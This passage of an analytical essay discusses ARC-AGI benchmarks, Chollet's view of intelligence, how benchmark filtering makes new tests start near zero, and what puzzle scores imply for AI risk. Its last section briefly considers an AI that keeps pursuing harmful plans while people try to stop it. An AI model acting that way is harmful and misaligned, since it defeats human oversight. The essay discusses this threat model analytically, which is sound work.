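Chollet had also made the stronger claim that the limitation was intrinsic. He told Patel that a neural network is one large curve fitted to data and can generalize only near that data. In his view, generalizing further would require a system that searches for programs, with neural networks suggesting what to try next. Reasoning models look like a counterexample, since they are still neural networks that write one token at a time.

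A defender can answer that a chain of reasoning is a kind of program written in ordinary language, and that reasoning models search among such programs. ARC Prize interpreted chains of thought this way in December 2025. The answer partly predates o3, since Chollet had already said that models needed a way to adapt while solving a problem, and that the best ARC system of the time would score only 1% or 2% without test-time training. But if a language model that has learned to reason counts as the hybrid he wanted, "language models can't do this" is a much weaker claim than it seemed in 2024.

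Explicit program search works to some extent without neural networks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a solver that uses none. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task, whereas the base models that ARC Prize tested in 2025 scored zero. Combined with NVARC, the winning system of 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. This supports Chollet's view that search supplies something base models lack. It doesn't show that the search has to happen outside a neural network, and commercial reasoning models have since passed 90%.

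### The forecast about action efficiency

Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, the ARC Prize Foundation expected that even an AI that could finish a game would need to explore much more than a person would. In September 2026, the Foundation acknowledged that this was no longer true of frontier AI.

This failed forecast matters more than a missed score because learning efficiency is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence and to ARC Prize's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the wasted moves in March were evidence that models lacked intelligence, the September result is evidence that they have some, at least in small games with fixed rules.

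People remain more efficient by other measures. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses on one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, while Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the price of running Astra also covers chips and any profit OpenAI makes. Astra also learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But this was already true of AI models when the Foundation made its forecast, and the forecast was about moves.

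### Why new tests start near zero

Narayanan objected to Moravec's paradox because researchers mostly notice tasks on which people and machines differ. Some benchmark makers go further and remove the questions that current models can answer. Those models therefore score near zero on the test at first, however capable they are in general.

Suppose a test maker writes 1,000 questions that people find easy, tries them on the best current model, and keeps only those it fails. The table compares the results when that model is strong and when it is weak. In each case, the next model solves every question its predecessor solved, plus 50 more.

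| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved, out of 1,000 | 900 | 400 |
| Failed questions, which become the benchmark | 100 | 600 |
| Score at launch | 0% | 0% |
| Questions the next model solves, out of 1,000 | 950 | 450 |
| Next model's score on the benchmark | 50% | 8% |

Both models score zero on the benchmark at launch, though one fails a tenth of all the easy questions and the other fails most of them. The launch score is therefore weak evidence of how large the general gap is or how long it will last. The later rise in the score can also exaggerate the improvement. The stronger model's successor scores 50% on the benchmark, up from 0%, but its success rate on all the easy questions is only five percentage points higher.

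Real filters are less exact. ZeroBench and Google DeepMind's elementary benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam*, filtered individual questions against models. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation screened games with random play and human testers, but it had already chosen a kind of task it expected to be hard for models. It explained this approach in March 2025, saying that ARC-AGI is meant to find gaps that don't close through "scaling up".

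Zeng and colleagues report that the best score on the hidden games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. At that rate, it would have reached about 11% in September, but Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. Nothing in ARC Prize's launch slogan, which compared people with AI, indicated that such a jump was coming.

We still learn something from the fact that easy questions a leading model fails can be found, but we learn more from how hard they are to find. In the example, the test maker has to throw away 90% of the questions for the strong model but only 40% for the weak one, which shows a general gap that isn't visible in the launch scores. Test makers could preserve this information by publishing how many questions they tried and rejected. When every model fails a whole format, as happened with the ARC-AGI-3 games in March, that is better evidence of a systematic weakness than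 failures on the same number of unrelated questions.

### When such tasks run out

In December 2024 Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible", a criterion quoted by ARC Prize. This avoids relying on one benchmark that developers could train for. It also answers the complaint that the Foundation moves the goalposts, since replacing beaten tests was the announced plan. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target".

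One easy task that AI fails is enough to show that the criterion hasn't been met, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A more practical measure is how long AI takes to score well on each new test. A commercial system first scored 85% or more five years after the release of ARC-AGI-1, 13 months after ARC-AGI-2 and just over five months after ARC-AGI-3.

Those times partly reflect how hard developers were trying. Knoop told Patel that very few people he asked in the year before the prize had heard of ARC. By the time ARC-AGI-3 came out, the major AI companies were reporting ARC scores for their new models. The original puzzles would therefore have lasted less than five years if companies had taken an interest from the start.

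By October 2026 AI had not met the criterion, because the best model still trailed people by nearly 38 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense. AI could become more capable than people at most work and still fail the criterion for a long time because of a few tasks that suit human eyes and experience. A game shown as 4,096 colour codes would similarly confuse people, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Chollet himself describes human intelligence as specialised.

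In another respect, the criterion is too lenient. Most people can't prove a new theorem or design a new medicine, so neither counts as an easy task. An AI could do everything that ordinary people find easy and still be unable to make discoveries.

According to The Decoder, Chollet offered a choice between two positions at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Either AGI is possible, and a true AGI will eventually solve the games because ordinary people can, or AI will always be an automation tool that needs human help with each new task. Astra worked out new games without a person's help, which counts against the second position. But the first position doesn't imply that any system that solves the games is an AGI, and the Foundation does not claim that Astra is one.

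### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, and Case and Danger describe it as a test of open-ended innovation. None of them says whether the tasks still have to be easy for ordinary people. A task can require invention and be easy if the invention is small, unlike a scientific breakthrough. For example, people who have never designed a game can make up a new rule for one, and children find new uses for household objects.

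If the Foundation drops the requirement, its benchmarks will lose the feature that it said set them apart. In March 2025, ARC Prize contrasted them with tests of "PhD++" skills. A test of invention that most people fail would be closer to those tests, and a low AI score on it would no longer show that AI lacks an ability most people have. The human baseline would have to come from unusually inventive people.

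Dropping the requirement would also mean conceding that it has become hard to devise short, self-contained tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, at least in the styles the Foundation uses. By Chollet's criterion, that would be a step towards AGI. It would not show that such tasks have run out, since Humanity's Sixth Sense has hundreds.

The Foundation's expectations about invention may date quickly too. In December 2025 ARC Prize described machines that efficiently adapt to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. Less than a year later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Faisal, the Foundation sees this as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, but still considers coming up with the problem or the concepts a separate ability. The distinction is reasonable,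 but a proof of a famous conjecture can also require new concepts, so the Foundation will need to say in advance what would count as invention.

### Puzzle scores and danger

There is a serious argument that a system that fails children's puzzles can't soon be dangerous. To do great harm on its own, an AI would have to keep going when its plans went wrong and people tried to stop it, and each countermeasure would put it in a new situation. Chollet told Patel, when talking about automation, that stored skills are enough only where nothing changes, and the same point applies here. If the puzzles measure how well a system adapts, a very low score suggests that people could stop it by doing something unexpected.

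However, a person can cause harm with a model's help by choosing the target, dealing with surprises, and using the model only for what it does well. Chollet also said that memorization could automate almost anything under stable conditions, which would include harmful work. A model may therefore need only one or two strong abilities to be dangerous when someone misuses it.

Puzzle scores are a poor guide to which strong abilities a model has. OpenAI noted in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet did badly on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody could have inferred the mathematical result from the ARC-AGI-3 score. The score was also low partly because the test harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and someone misusing the model would not have to use such a harness.

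The word "soon" is the weakest part of the inference. Even if a score of 7.8% had been good evidence in July that AI couldn't adapt to new situations, it would have been out of date by September. A failure is reassuring only if the harm in question requires the missing ability, and only until a new model comes out. Testing directly for dangerous abilities is more useful. ARC Prize said in January 2025 that its benchmark was not an attempt to measure AI risk.

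Failures at easy tasks can also be a reason for more concern. Son warns in *ARC Prize benchmark reveals AI systems score under 1%* that people wrongly credit AI with humanlike intelligence as it becomes part of daily life, and so misjudge what it can do. The scores behind that warning were out of date within months, but the warning doesn't depend on them. GPT-6 Astra beats most people at unfamiliar games, yet it told researchers that a diver could clearly see a fish behind him. Someone who knew only about the games might trust it to judge what a driver can see.
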